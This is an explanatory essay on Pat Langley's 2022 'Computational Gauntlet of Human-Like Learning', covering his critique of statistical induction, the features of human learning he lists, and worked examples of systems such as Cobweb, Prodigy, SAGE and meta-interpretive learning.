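# Pat Langley's "The Computational Gauntlet of Human-Like Learning"

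## What did Langley ask of AI researchers, and why?

*The Computational Gauntlet of Human-Like Learning* (2022) is a six-page paper in which Pat Langley, a researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science, challenges his colleagues to build systems that learn as people do. Machine learning is the branch of AI concerned with programs that improve through experience. Langley recalls that early researchers in the field worked in close contact with cognitive psychology, which their successors no longer do. He identifies seven characteristics of human learning and argues that machines with these characteristics would have better ways to acquire expertise than "statistical induction over massive training sets". He uses mathematics and driving as examples because people learn both effectively.

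Langley presented the paper in February 2022 at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in the "Blue Sky" track for papers that propose new directions. The paper poses a problem and points to existing systems that partly solve it. The gauntlet of the title is the set of characteristics of human learning, which serve as obstacles that a learning system has to get through. A machine counts as a human-like learner if its learning shows the main features that psychologists find in people's, whether or not its parts resemble neurons.

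Langley has worked on machine learning since its founding years. He was founding editor of the journal *Machine Learning* in 1986 and of *Advances in Cognitive Systems* in 2012, according to the biography for his University of Southern California talk on the paper. By 2025, Georgia Tech's *Upcoming Events* (2025) listed him as a principal research scientist at its research institute. Some of his work concerns cognitive architectures, programs that model the parts of a mind that stay the same from task to task, such as its memories and the processes that use them. His best-known early program, Bacon, rediscovered laws from the history of science. *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery* (Langley, 2024) describes how Bacon searched through algebraic combinations of measured variables for one with a constant value. For a fixed quantity of gas, for instance, pressure, volume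 and temperature can all change, but pressure times volume divided by temperature stays constant. A program that finds this combination has found the ideal gas law, as an equation that a scientist can read.

### Learning by adjusting weights

Bacon makes a useful contrast with the way most current AI systems learn. These systems are neural networks, and what a network has learned sits in its weights: a long list of numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine which output the network computes from a given input. Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function, L, measures how far the network's outputs fall from the right answers on the training examples. Its gradient, ∇L(w), gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would grow if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

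w ← w − η∇L(w)

The new weights are the current weights w minus the gradient multiplied by η, a small number called the learning rate that sets the size of the step.

A network with one weight can illustrate the rule. The network multiplies its input by w, and its only training example pairs the input 2 with the answer 6, so the ideal weight is 3. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the squared error is 16, and the gradient is −16, so the loss falls as w rises. With η = 0.05, the first step raises the weight to 1.8 and reduces the loss to 5.76. The second raises the weight to 2.28 and reduces the loss to about 2.07. The weight approaches 3 gradually, and no single step could be described as the point where the program understood the pattern.

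Training a real network repeats this step over many batches of examples. Each weight affects many of the network's outputs, so a large step that suited the latest examples would tend to worsen the fit to earlier ones. The steps therefore have to be small, and training needs many examples.

Induction goes from particular cases to a general regularity, and statistical induction does so by fitting a model to many examples. Gradient descent is the dominant way of doing this today. Langley wants machines to acquire cognitive structures, which are discrete units of knowledge such as a concept, a rule or a skill. In his undated slides *Intelligent Behavior in Humans and Machines*, he notes that early learning programs did acquire such structures and were not concerned with "tuning statistical parameters".

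Langley accepts the use of numerical methods. His 2024 survey of discovery programs includes LaGrange, a 1995 system that searches through discrete terms for a differential equation and then uses gradient descent to estimate the equation's parameters. So the disagreement is about whether a program should rely mainly on searching for a structure or on adjusting numbers. *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It compares reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, with simulated learners that divide the job among several specialised mechanisms, and attributes much of the simulated learners' greater efficiency to how those mechanisms cooperate. This is evidence for Langley's general direction, but a comparison with reinforcement learning doesn't show how such learners would fare against a network already trained on a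 vast body of text.

### Psychology as a guide to the search

Langley had been making a version of this case for 36 years. In *Human and Machine Learning* (1986), an editorial for the first volume of *Machine Learning*, he began from the idea, then central to AI, that intelligent behaviour involves search through many possibilities and that knowledge of the domain keeps the search manageable. He applied this idea to science. Machine learning researchers search a vast space of possible learning methods, so knowledge of a learner that already works should help them decide where to look. Psychologists had established many regularities of human learning for which nobody had yet proposed a mechanism. Each could rule out some candidate methods and suggest others.

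Langley cited two successes. The first was EPAM, which Edward Feigenbaum described in 1963 as a model of how people memorise nonsense syllables. EPAM sorted items through a network of tests, and it learned by adding tests to distinguish similar items and by adding detail to what it stored about each one. It reproduced several laboratory findings, including the serial position effect, in which a person's memory for an item depends on its place in the list. EPAM's design also influenced a 1966 program called CLS, which led to ID3, a well-known method for learning decision trees from examples.

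The second was the production system, a set of if–then rules together with a short-term memory of current facts. On each cycle, the system carries out a rule whose conditions the facts satisfy. Allen Newell had proposed production systems in 1967 as a model of human thought, partly because they can learn incrementally, adding one rule at a time. John Anderson later used them to explain how practice turns facts a person can state into rules the person simply follows, and how small rules merge into larger ones. His theory accounted for both the speed that comes with practice and *Einstellung*, the habit of sticking to a familiar method when an easier one is available. By the mid-1980s, nearly all research on learning to guide search used production systems, and most of it was done by people with no interest in psychology.

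These cases show that psychology had supplied good ideas, which is all the search argument needs. They do not show that a method improves the closer it stays to human learning. ID3 suggests otherwise, since it descended from a psychological model but builds its tree from a whole set of examples at once, which no person does. Langley claimed no more than this in 1986. He called modelling human behaviour a minority interest that deserved more effort, but said the field should not confine itself to it. He also granted that some of the field's greatest practical achievements were poor models of human learning, much as planes are poor imitations of birds. The 2022 paper goes further, claiming that the features of human learning offer better ways to acquire expertise than the prevailing method. That claim is about results, so it needs a different kind of evidence.

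### The drift

By the late 1990s Langley thought the field was moving away from him, though at that point he objected mainly to the narrowing range of tasks researchers studied, rather than to statistics. In an invited talk at AAAI, *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems* (1997), he welcomed the new variety of methods. In 1986 most researchers had recognised only programs that learned logical rules or decision trees, but ten years later they also accepted neural networks, probabilistic methods and methods that store past cases. He argued, however, that researchers now concentrated on simple classification (assigning an item to one of several categories) and simple reactive behaviour, and had lost sight of AI's original aim, a complete agent that perceives, plans, acts and communicates.

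He had mundane explanations for this. A public repository of data sets at the University of California, Irvine, had made classification experiments very easy to run, companies that wanted to mine their data rewarded such work, and the leading approach to reinforcement learning attracted followers with its elegant mathematics. In the later slides, he adds faster processors and larger memories, which favoured blind search and statistical schemes, and what he calls an obsession with quantitative metrics. These causes don't imply that the newer methods were worse, but they do suggest that researchers left the older programme for convenience, without having shown that it failed. Langley's case for returning to it depends on that point.

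The talk also described work that went against the trend, such as CHILL, a program by John Zelle and Raymond Mooney that learned to parse sentences. It began with rules so general that they accepted many ungrammatical sentences. It then used correct parses of the training sentences to sort each rule's applications into legal and illegal ones, and learned narrower rules from the difference. Its results were comparable to those of statistical methods on text collections that statistical researchers used for their own tests. In 1997 this was fair evidence against the view that explicit rules could not compete. However, CHILL still learned by induction from hand-labelled sentences, so its success was about how knowledge is represented and had little to do with learning from fewer examples.

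Two other passages of the 1997 talk come closer to the later challenge. Langley observed that expert performance almost always goes with expert memory. Psychologists explain this memory by the acquisition of chunks, which are units built from smaller units, down to basic percepts and actions. Machine learning researchers had nearly stopped working on anything comparable. Langley also pointed out that some learning involves no generalisation over cases. When astronomers observed the first pulsar, they used what they knew of stars and physics to construct a model of that one object. Langley called machine learning "a field obsessed with induction" for neglecting this kind of learning.

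Langley wrote about the state of the discipline again in *The changing science of machine learning* (2011), an editorial published in the journal's 25th anniversary year. KDnuggets (2011), a data science news site, listed it among the editor's choice articles.

### The argument in 2022

Langley states his mature position most bluntly in a one-page summary of the AAAI paper, written for a workshop on human-like computing held in England in September 2022. In the summary, also titled *The Computational Gauntlet of Human-Like Learning*, he grants machine learning "impressive advances" but complains that it has given up much of what its founders understood. He thinks researchers are now "overly reliant" on statistics drawn from very large collections of data, though he does not say that statistical methods fail.

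Langley bases the challenge on how people learn. They acquire a new piece of knowledge rapidly, from a few cases. He holds that they can do this because they learn one structure at a time, from one experience at a time, and use existing knowledge to interpret each experience. A machine that learned the same way should therefore also need few cases. Programs such as Cobweb (1987) and Prodigy (1990) already show that a machine can learn this way.

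The argument depends mostly on its second step, that people learn quickly *because* they learn piece by piece. Few would dispute that people learn quickly in the sort of case Langley has in mind, such as a student following a worked example in algebra. But the second step is an explanation of that speed, and if a different explanation is right, machines could learn as quickly in some other way. The argument also depends on what "better" means. If it means needing fewer examples, the advantage matters most where examples are scarce, and the case is weaker where they are cheap and plentiful. Langley's own specialty is a good example of scarcity, since most sciences, as Langley pointed out in 2024, have only small or moderate samples because collecting data is difficult and expensive.

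### Proposals to the field

The 2022 paper closes with ways to encourage more research on human-like learning. The workshop abstract proposes using findings from psychology as new criteria for evaluating learning systems. A contest that scores only final accuracy gives no extra credit to a program that reaches it with ten examples instead of ten million. In the related field of scientific discovery, Langley has proposed a measure of this kind, which counts how many observations or experiments a system needs before it finds a known law. He also proposes testing these systems in simulated laboratories, where the right answer is known, and judging them by several criteria, including predictive accuracy.

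Langley's 1997 proposals concerned the AI profession and the return to complete agents more than human-like learning. He suggested that those who select papers and speakers should favour researchers who place their work in a broad context, even with preliminary results, over those who obtain quick results on simple tasks. He recognised that this would be difficult because many reviewers were recent PhDs trained to believe in their own narrow paradigm. Graduate programmes would therefore have to change too, and teach machine learning students about planning, vision and knowledge representation. He also wanted AI to reorganise into subfields that each tackle a limited domain, such as mobile robots, where perception, planning and learning have to work together.

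### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nine months after the AAAI conference. ChatGPT made the general public familiar with large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text from enormous quantities of writing. On 14 February 2023, Langley gave a talk at Stanford under the paper's title. Its abstract repeats the challenge almost word for word and does not mention such models. His 2024 paper on scientific discovery comments once on the excitement over "generative AI", noting that the spaces discovery programs search are generative too, because a starting point and a set of operators produce the candidates. The same paper includes AlphaFold, a neural network that infers the structure of proteins, among the partly integrated systems that could serve as role models.

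A year later, in *Learning Hierarchical Task Knowledge for Planning* (2025), Langley credited machine learning with recent successes in vision, language and game playing. He also applied the human standard to programs much like those he recommends, which learn explicit, structured knowledge of how to break a task into subtasks. He found that they still learn when to apply that knowledge more slowly than people, who master a new skill from a few examples.

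Langley does not judge large language models in any of these texts. Readers may well extend the 2022 criticism to them, since their training is statistical induction over a massive training set. The criticism applies less clearly to in-context learning, in which a trained model can pick up a task from a few examples in its input with no change to its weights. Langley leaves open whether this would count in the gauntlet.

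## Which features of human learning must a system show?

Langley counts seven characteristics of human learning in the abstract of the AAAI paper, but lists only six in his workshop summary from the same year.

Two of the six features concern the result of learning. A learner's knowledge should consist of separate units, and the learner should be able to combine them on a new task. Three others concern the process. The learner should acquire the units one at a time, take experiences as they arrive, and use existing knowledge to make sense of them. The sixth is speed, which Langley expects to follow from that process. He presents all six as findings of cognitive psychology, but the summary cites no experiments to support them.

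A pupil learning to solve 3x + 5 = 20 can illustrate all of these features. In one lesson, the pupil learns to subtract the constant from both sides, which leaves 3x = 15. In a later lesson, the pupil learns to divide both sides by the coefficient, the number that multiplies x, which gives x = 5. The pupil then applies both rules to 4x + 7 = 31, which nobody has demonstrated, and finds that x = 6.

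### Separate units that combine

Langley calls the units modular cognitive structures. He leaves their form open, specifying "only that expertise consists of discrete mental elements". Langley, Shrobe and Katz (2020) were more specific in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of Rapid Procedure Acquisition from Written Instructions*, which analyses how a machine might learn procedures from manuals. They described such knowledge as a set of distinct elements, such as rules or skills, rather than "a black box or opaque mathematical function". Any one task needs only some of the elements.

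Some units are concepts or chunks rather than rules. *A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks* (Singaravadivelan and Langley, 2026) defines a concept as a structure that denotes a set of things or situations and describes them by their regularities. A chunk denotes a collection of things in a particular arrangement. For the pupil, "coefficient" is a concept, while 3x is a chunk made up of a number and an unknown that the pupil reads as one term.

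One test of modularity is to remove a unit and see whether the others still work. A pupil who forgets how to divide by the coefficient can still turn 3x + 5 = 20 into 3x = 15. A system fails this test if nobody can remove or correct one rule without disturbing the rest. Gradient descent is not designed to keep rules separate, and the same weights may be used for both subtraction and division.

Some of the best support for this feature comes from the psychologist John Anderson (1993), who argued that people acquire a complex skill by learning simple rules separately. He reported that tutoring programs based on this research greatly accelerated learning. These results are good evidence that dividing a skill into rules is useful for teaching, but weaker evidence that the mind stores the rules as separate items, since a good lesson plan could work for other reasons.

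"Modular" is also a loose word. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) treats modularity as a feature of human cognition that also emerges in language models. The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills* describes a network that learned several tasks by breaking them into patterns of computation it could recombine. These modules form as a by-product of training and researchers find them afterwards, whereas Langley's are units that the learner creates, each about the size of a single rule or concept. A network might therefore satisfy the 2022 wording and still not be modular in the sense Langley, Shrobe and Katz intended.

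Langley has since conceded part of this point, accepting with Singaravadivelan that one can view the nodes of a neural network both as graded concepts and as chunks that combine simpler elements. But both object that training updates weights without creating new structures, and that networks forget and learn slowly. These objections are mostly about the learning process, so features of process matter more to the dispute than features of result.

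Composition is the ability to retrieve the relevant units and combine them while performing a task. The pupil does this to solve 4x + 7 = 31. A system fails if it can solve x + 5 = 20 and 3x = 15 but needs more training before it can solve an equation that requires both steps. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), an earlier challenge to the field, includes much the same requirement, "recombining representations without needing to retrain".

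Besides having the right units, the learner must put them in a workable order. Langley and Shrobe (2021), in *Hierarchical Problem Networks for Knowledge-Based Planning*, give the example of building a tower with block A on block B and B on block C. A planner that puts A on B first will have to undo that step, so they add a condition to the rule for stacking A that blocks the rule until B is on C. The pupil has a similar problem. The pupil can divide first, but must then divide the 5 as well, which leaves awkward fractions. Dividing only 3x and 20 gives the wrong answer.

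Gradient descent allows composition but does not require it, because the loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training examples. A network could reach a low loss by learning two operations and combining them, or by fitting two-step equations as a separate class. Only testing it on equations unlike those in training would show which it had done.

### One unit and one experience at a time

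Piecemeal learning means that people acquire one structure at a time until they cover the domain. This should produce uneven competence. For example, after the first algebra lesson, a pupil can reliably remove constants from an equation but has no idea what to do with 3x = 15. A system fails if all its abilities improve together gradually rather than in such stages. Gradient descent tends to produce that pattern because each step may change every weight. However, a test would have to track individual rules, because a learner that acquired hundreds of rules in sudden jumps could still show a smooth curve if researchers plotted only its total score.

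Human skill grows through tuning as well as the addition of units. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) says that cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar assume people learn procedures partly by composing them and partly by reinforcement, which adjusts the numerical weights used to choose actions. Langley allows for such tuning, since he writes that people acquire structures and then refine them. His claim is best read as an account of how new units arise.

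Learning must also be incremental, meaning that the learner processes one experience at a time and keeps performing as it learns. This is a separate requirement from piecemeal learning, because a piecemeal learner could still study a thousand examples before forming each rule. A pupil learns from one equation and uses the result on the next. A system fails the requirement if it must collect its examples first and stop work while it learns from them. Neural networks usually learn this way, making repeated passes over a stored collection of examples, and their weights then stay fixed while people use them.

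That is more a convention than a necessity, because a programmer can apply gradient descent to single examples as they arrive. The problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys what the network learned before. The usual remedies are to mix old examples in with the new ones or to penalise changes to important weights. *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (2026) cites work on a version of Cobweb for images that resists forgetting without either remedy. A follow-up study attributed this to how the program updates its knowledge, which is to calculate each change directly from a formula instead of using gradient descent. If that is right, the forgetting comes from the update method and not from incremental learning itself.

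One drawback of incremental learning is that the order of experiences can affect the result. A pupil who has seen only equations like 3x + 5 = 20 may conclude that one always subtracts the number, and then get 3x − 5 = 10 wrong. A learner that compared both equations from the start would be less likely to make this mistake. Singaravadivelan and Langley acknowledge the problem in Cobweb, which reduces it by merging and splitting categories as it learns. In a 2025 review of programs that learn to plan, Langley called both incremental and batch processing legitimate. He therefore treats incremental learning as a requirement for human-like learning, but not for every useful learner.

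### Learning from what one already knows

In knowledge-guided learning, the learner uses existing knowledge to interpret a new experience. Langley and colleagues describe this as abduction, which is reasoning from a particular case to a plausible explanation. The learner explains the case by linking it to structures it already has, then uses the explanation to decide what to add. Langley and colleagues also expect learning to be cumulative, with later structures building on earlier ones.

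The pupil's first worked example shows why this matters. The teacher writes 3x + 5 = 20 and, below it, 3x = 15. The 15 is 20 minus 5, but it is also 3 times 5, so a pupil who looked only at the numbers could infer that the rule is to multiply the coefficient by the constant. That pupil would then turn 4x + 7 = 31 into 4x = 28, and would need at least one more example to find the mistake. A pupil who knows that an equation stays true only if both sides change in the same way can reject the rule at once.

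A system fails on this feature if what it learns from an example doesn't depend on what it already knows. Taken literally, most neural networks pass this test, because the gradient depends on the current weights, which depend on earlier training. But Langley also wants the learner to explain the example using what it knows and to store a new structure based on that explanation. Ordinary gradient descent has no such step, and it usually starts from random weights, which contain no knowledge to use.

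### Mathematics and driving

Langley's abstract does not specify a level of mathematics. The features fit school algebra especially well, since teachers introduce one procedure at a time and show worked examples. They fit advanced mathematics less obviously, since people may not know beforehand which units a solution will need.

A learner driver also acquires separate procedures, such as checking the mirrors before pulling out or giving way at a junction, and combines them on unfamiliar roads. The driver already has useful knowledge from years as a passenger and pedestrian. By contrast, Langley, Shrobe and Katz describe vehicle controllers that researchers trained on traces of expert behaviour or by trial and error in simulators. They grant that the controllers are robust, but complain that the training takes far too many cases and usually yields expertise that people cannot interpret.

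Driving is still the harder case for Langley. A driver can state the rule for giving way, but keeping a car in its lane takes continuous small corrections, which look more like tuning numbers. Langley and colleagues restricted their proposal to qualitative procedures, which could guide physical actions but not automate them fully. A driver needs both kinds of skill, and the six features describe the rules of the road better than steering.

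### Does the process explain the speed?

The last feature is that people acquire and refine cognitive structures rapidly, "each from small numbers of training cases". The small number applies to each structure, so someone who knows ten thousand structures may have needed many times that number of cases in all. Langley gives no threshold, but *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* contrasts tens of examples for people with tens of thousands for data-driven deep learning, the training of large neural networks. A system that needed thousands of equations to learn the subtraction rule would fail however "small" is interpreted. Gradient descent tends to need many cases because its steps have to be small.

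Langley credits three features of the learning process with this speed, but they contribute unequally. Piecemeal learning divides up the search. Suppose a pupil can imagine ten operations for each step of a two-step solution. Learning the whole solution at once means considering 10 × 10 = 100 candidates, while learning the steps separately means considering 10 + 10 = 20. For this reduction, the pupil must see the intermediate line or practise equations that need only one step. Prior knowledge helps more directly, by ruling out candidates before the pupil tries them, as with the two explanations of the 15.

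Of these features, incremental processing contributes least to the speed of learning. Gradient descent on one example at a time is incremental but still slow, and a pupil who compares three worked equations side by side may well learn faster than one who sees them on different days. Incremental processing does help indirectly, because a learner can use what it learned from each lesson to guide the next.

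*Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* offers a rival explanation, that specialised mechanisms cooperate. One learner in the study has a single mechanism that maps situations directly to actions, as in reinforcement learning. Another has three, which separately learn how to produce a step, where in the problem to apply it and when to take it. An intermediate version keeps the "how" mechanism and merges the other two. Such cooperation is compatible with Langley's six features, but the explanation attributes the advantage to a division of labour that none of them includes.

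Work in Langley's own field gives a further reason for caution. Some programs that learn to plan analyse one solution at a time and work out why it succeeded. They can learn from a single case, but the conditions they attach to a rule may be too narrow, as if the pupil decided that the subtraction rule applied only when the constant was 5. Others compare many solutions statistically, usually in a batch, and find more general conditions but need more data. Langley noted in 2025 that nobody had compared the two approaches experimentally. Doing so would be one of the more direct tests of his claim.

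A system that learns incrementally, adds new structures and uses earlier ones to interpret each new case may still need more than a handful of cases. TRELLIS, the program that Singaravadivelan and Langley built to learn grammar, works this way. In tests on small artificial languages, its errors fell to about 20 per cent almost immediately and then declined gradually over 320 training sentences. However, TRELLIS accepts a phrase as familiar only if it belongs to a category with more than 30 earlier cases, a threshold its designers chose for reliability. It also starts with no grammar, so at first it has little knowledge to guide it.

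### What counts as a few cases?

The number of cases means little unless we know what each one contains. TRELLIS receives every training sentence with a tree that shows how the words group into phrases, which is far more informative than the words alone. A pupil may receive even more information in a single experience. Langley, Shrobe and Katz observe that people benefit greatly from explicit instruction, and the sentence "subtract the constant from both sides" gives the pupil the whole rule.

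Earlier experience is harder to account for. The pupil who learns the subtraction rule from two examples has already spent years learning arithmetic and language. Langley's machines also start with prior knowledge, though a programmer usually provides it. The learner that Langley and Choi (2006) describe begins with the basic skills of its domain, including when each applies and what it does. Langley, Shrobe and Katz assume a learner that already knows the relevant actions and their effects, the concepts that describe the situation, and enough grammar to read the instructions.

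If all this experience counts, then people do not learn algebra from few cases, and much of what the machines know came from no cases at all. If it doesn't count, then neither should a neural network's long earlier training when it learns something new. The second reading suits Langley's list better, because one of his features is the use of existing knowledge. On that reading, the question is how many cases a learner needs for one new structure, given everything it knew before. But this also weakens his objection to massive training sets, because they could count as the network's equivalent of schooling.

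## How do the systems Langley offers as models learn?

Langley's role models start with very different amounts of knowledge. In the workshop summary, he names four systems that he says run the gauntlet successfully: Cobweb, Prodigy, SAGE and MIL (meta-interpretive learning). For a 2023 talk at Stanford, he promised five systems and made a slightly weaker claim, that they pass "most of the gauntlet's obstacles". Langley doesn't name the fifth in either text. The weaker claim is safer because even Cobweb lacks one of the six features.

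### Cobweb

Cobweb sorts things into classes that nobody has defined for it. In *Knowledge Acquisition Via Incremental Conceptual Clustering*, Fisher (1987) gave the program each case as a list of attributes with values, such as "covering: feathers". The program stores what it learns as a tree of concepts. The root covers every case so far, the nodes below it cover narrower classes, and the leaves are individual cases. Each node records how many cases it covers and how many of them have each value, so Cobweb can calculate, for example, the probability that a member of the class flies.

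A new case enters at the root and moves down, and the counts change along its path. At each node Cobweb tries out four changes to the classes below. It can add the case to the class that fits best, create a new class for it, merge the two best-fitting classes, or split the best one into its subclasses. It keeps whichever change gives the highest category utility, a measure that the psychologists Mark Gluck and James Corter devised to predict which level of a classification people recognise fastest ("bird", for instance, rather than "animal" or "robin"):

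CU = (1/n) Σₖ P(Cₖ) [ΣᵢΣⱼ P(Aᵢ=Vᵢⱼ|Cₖ)² − ΣᵢΣⱼ P(Aᵢ=Vᵢⱼ)²]

Here n is the number of classes, P(Cₖ) is the share of cases in class k, and Aᵢ=Vᵢⱼ means that attribute i has its jth value. The squares come from a guessing game in which a player guesses each value as often as it occurs. If two thirds of a class fly, the player guesses "flies" two thirds of the time and makes that guess correctly in (2/3)² of cases. The first double sum is therefore the expected number of attributes the player guesses correctly for a member of the class, and the second is the expected number when the class is unknown. Category utility is the gain from knowing the class, divided by the number of classes.

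Suppose Cobweb has seen two birds (feathers, flies, lays eggs) and two mammals (fur, walks, bears live young). Without the classes, every value has a probability of 1/2, so the player expects 3 × (1/4 + 1/4) = 1.5 correct guesses. Within either class all three attributes are certain. Each class holds half the animals, so:

CU = 1/2 × [0.5 × (3 − 1.5) + 0.5 × (3 − 1.5)] = 0.75

A penguin now arrives, with feathers, a walk and eggs. Three of the five animals have feathers, three walk and three lay eggs, so the baseline becomes 3 × [(3/5)² + (2/5)²] = 1.56. If the penguin joins the birds, covering and eggs stay certain within the class, but movement contributes only (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.556, for a total of 2.556. If it joins the mammals, only walking stays certain, and the total is 2.111. If it gets a class of its own, every class remains perfectly predictable. The scores are:

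- Join the birds: 1/2 × [0.6 × (2.556 − 1.56) + 0.4 × (3 − 1.56)] = 0.587
- Create a new class: 1/3 × [0.4 × 1.44 + 0.4 × 1.44 + 0.2 × 1.44] = 0.480
- Join the mammals: 1/2 × [0.6 × (2.111 − 1.56) + 0.4 × (3 − 1.56)] = 0.453

Splitting the birds and putting the penguin with one of them would score 0.413. Merging birds and mammals would score 0, because a single class of five animals has the same proportions as the root.

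So Cobweb puts the penguin with the birds. Without the division by n, creating a new class would have scored higher, 1.44 against 1.173. A class with one member is always perfectly predictable, so without the division Cobweb would tend to give every animal its own class. The program then repeats the comparison one level down, where the penguin becomes a subclass of bird. If Cobweb is later given a feathered egg-layer whose movement is unknown, the bird node now assigns a probability of 2/3 that it flies.

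Fisher tested Cobweb on 47 cases of soybean disease, each with 35 attributes. Without seeing any diagnosis, it formed classes that matched the four diseases, though it needed three passes through the data. Fisher then added the diagnosis as one more attribute. After five cases, the tree gave the right diagnosis for 88 per cent of the remaining 42, and after ten it was right every time. Always guessing the most common disease would be right 36 per cent of the time.

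That is fast learning, but Fisher traced it to the regularity of the domain. Diagnosis is the attribute that depends most on the others. Averaged over all the attributes, Cobweb reached 87 per cent accuracy after half the cases, against 74 per cent for always guessing the most common value. In artificial domains, the number of cases it needed seemed to grow exponentially as the classes became less distinct. An incremental, piecemeal process can therefore be quick or slow, depending on how closely the attributes are related.

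Cobweb lacks composition, as Singaravadivelan and Langley acknowledge. Their program TRELLIS adds it by running two Cobweb trees side by side. One tree groups phrases by their parts, and the other groups words and phrases by their neighbours. TRELLIS parses a sentence by joining adjacent elements into phrases that match groups in the trees. It can also produce grammatical sentences that were not in its training set by reversing the process, expanding a sentence into phrases and then words.

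### Prodigy, SAGE and meta-interpretive learning

Prodigy is a planner that takes a problem and a description of every available action, including the conditions the action requires and its effects. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal and records its choices in a trace. Steven Minton's learning component takes a choice from the trace and uses the action descriptions to prove why it succeeded or failed. In Langley and Shrobe's tower example, putting A on B too early fails because B cannot move while A is on top of it. The proof doesn't depend on which blocks these are, so Prodigy can store a general control rule against stacking anything on a block that still has to move. It can learn a rule from a single trace. Too many rules slow the planner down because it has to check them all, so Prodigy keeps only those that save more time than they take to check.

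SAGE learns relational concepts, which depend on how parts are arranged. Each case is a set of relations, such as "the left post supports the beam". The program compares a new case with stored ones by structural analogy, matching objects that play the same role even if they look different. A brick arch and a stone arch match because both have two uprights supporting a crosspiece. When a match is close enough, SAGE merges the cases into a generalisation. Two similar cases can start a concept, and later ones refine it.

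Meta-interpretive learning, which Stephen Muggleton and colleagues developed, produces short logic programs from examples, known relations and rule templates. One template is "x has relation P to y if x has relation Q to some z, and z has relation R to y." Suppose the system has a list of parents and their children, and its one example is that Ann is Carl's grandparent. It tries to prove the example, succeeds by setting P to "grandparent" and both Q and R to "parent", and adopts the resulting rule. A single example can be enough because the templates leave so few candidate rules, and a learned relation can appear in later rules. Langley cites a 2018 version that learns visual categories.

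### Does Cobweb learn as people do?

Fisher warned in 1987 that Cobweb was a general-purpose clustering method and "should not be regarded as a cognitive model", although he had built a descendant of it that could serve as one. Lian, Varma and MacLellan (2024), in *Cobweb*, tested the program on two classic experiments on human categories. They took its predictions from both the leaf of the tree where a case ended up and the "basic" node, which is the node on the case's path with the highest category utility.

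The earlier of Lian and colleagues' two tests compared Cobweb with people who had learned to sort nine simple figures into two categories and then classified those nine and seven new ones. Cobweb's answers correlated with theirs at 0.77 when it used its leaves and 0.71 when it used its basic nodes. The original experimenters cared most about two of the figures. The first resembled the average member of its category, and the second more closely resembled particular members. People classified the second correctly 88 per cent of the time and the first 78 per cent. Cobweb's leaves gave 75 per cent for the second and 73.5 for the first, and its basic nodes scored the first slightly higher. Lian and colleagues see this as flexibility between two styles of categorisation, but it also means that Cobweb hardly reproduced the experiment's main effect.

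The other test used six ways of dividing eight figures into two categories, ranging from a rule about one attribute to an arbitrary split. People went through the figures 24 times. Cobweb's basic nodes produced learning curves that correlated with the human ones at 0.91 or higher on four of the six tasks, but at −0.38 on the arbitrary split. The leaves handled the arbitrary split well but modeled people poorly on two other tasks, where they were perfect after a single round and people took longer. The basic nodes matched the human order of difficulty better after the first round, and the leaves matched it better after the last. Cobweb has no rule for switching between the two levels, so part of the fit depends on which one the researchers choose.

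### Words, pictures and forgetting

Langley helped extend Cobweb to language. In *Efficient Induction of Language Models Via Probabilistic Concept Formation*, MacLellan, Matsakis and Langley (2022) gave it one word at a time, with up to four neighbouring words on each side. Their Word variant records the neighbours as plain words. The Leaf variant replaces each neighbour with the leaf where Cobweb files it. The Path variant also records all the concepts above that leaf, so similar neighbours count as partly the same.

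MacLellan and colleagues used 374 sentences from Sherlock Holmes stories. To create artificial synonyms, they copied the sentences five times and gave frequent words a different label in each copy ("door-1", "door-2"). To create homonyms, they kept the frequent words and relabelled all the words around them instead. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the Path variant separated the homonyms almost perfectly and the Word variant scored about 0.25. Word did better at grouping synonyms, and Leaf was close to chance on both tasks. In a test of how quickly the programs came to recall synonyms, Word and Path beat Word2Vec, a neural method that represents each word as a list of numbers. But Word2Vec normally trains on far more text, and the Cobweb variants had access to the target word while Word2Vec had to predict it from its neighbours. The results are good evidence that Cobweb can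 learn something from a few hundred sentences, but they reveal little about language learning on any larger scale.

Work on images gives a fairer comparison. In *Incremental Concept Formation over Visual Images Without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Barari, Lian and MacLellan (2024) tested a version called Cobweb/4V on a standard collection of handwritten digits. They compared it with a simple neural network and a convolutional one, whose design suits it to finding local patterns in images. Cobweb/4V learned faster than the convolutional network at the very start, but had fallen behind it by 1,000 examples. At that point Cobweb/4V classified 80.2 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 78.7 for the simple network and 85.4 for the convolutional one. After all 60,000 examples, Cobweb/4V and the simple network were level at 95.1 per cent, and the convolutional network reached 97.4.

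Cobweb/4V's advantage in retention was much larger. Barari and colleagues showed each program all the training images of one digit, along with 600 of each other digit, followed by nine batches without the chosen digit. By the end, the ordinary networks recognised almost none of that digit's test images. Networks that rehearsed a sample of 1,000 stored images declined more slowly but still badly. Cobweb/4V still recognised 93.7 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours it, because Cobweb keeps its training cases as leaves, while the rehearsing networks could store only 1,000 images at a time. Barari and colleagues reply that stored cases are no use if the program can't find them, and that Cobweb/4V consults at most 300 nodes for a prediction, many of them general concepts rather than single images.

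Simple arithmetic explains part of this stability. Each node stores the average brightness of every pixel, m, and the nth image to reach the node, with brightness x, changes that average as follows:

m ← m + (x − m)/n

The result is the exact average of the images, whatever their order, so an old image counts as much as a new one. Gradient descent with a fixed step gives recent examples more influence. Barari, Kim and MacLellan (2025) credited Cobweb's update method in the follow-up study, *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation*. To separate its effect from others, they built CobwebNN, a neural network that also arranges concepts in a tree but learns by gradient descent. Their tests on four sets of images also suggested that changing only a few nodes at a time reduces interference. Restructuring the tree mainly helped with learning new material,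 so adding discrete structures, the part of the process that Langley stresses most, was not the main protection against forgetting.

### Learning arithmetic from a tutor

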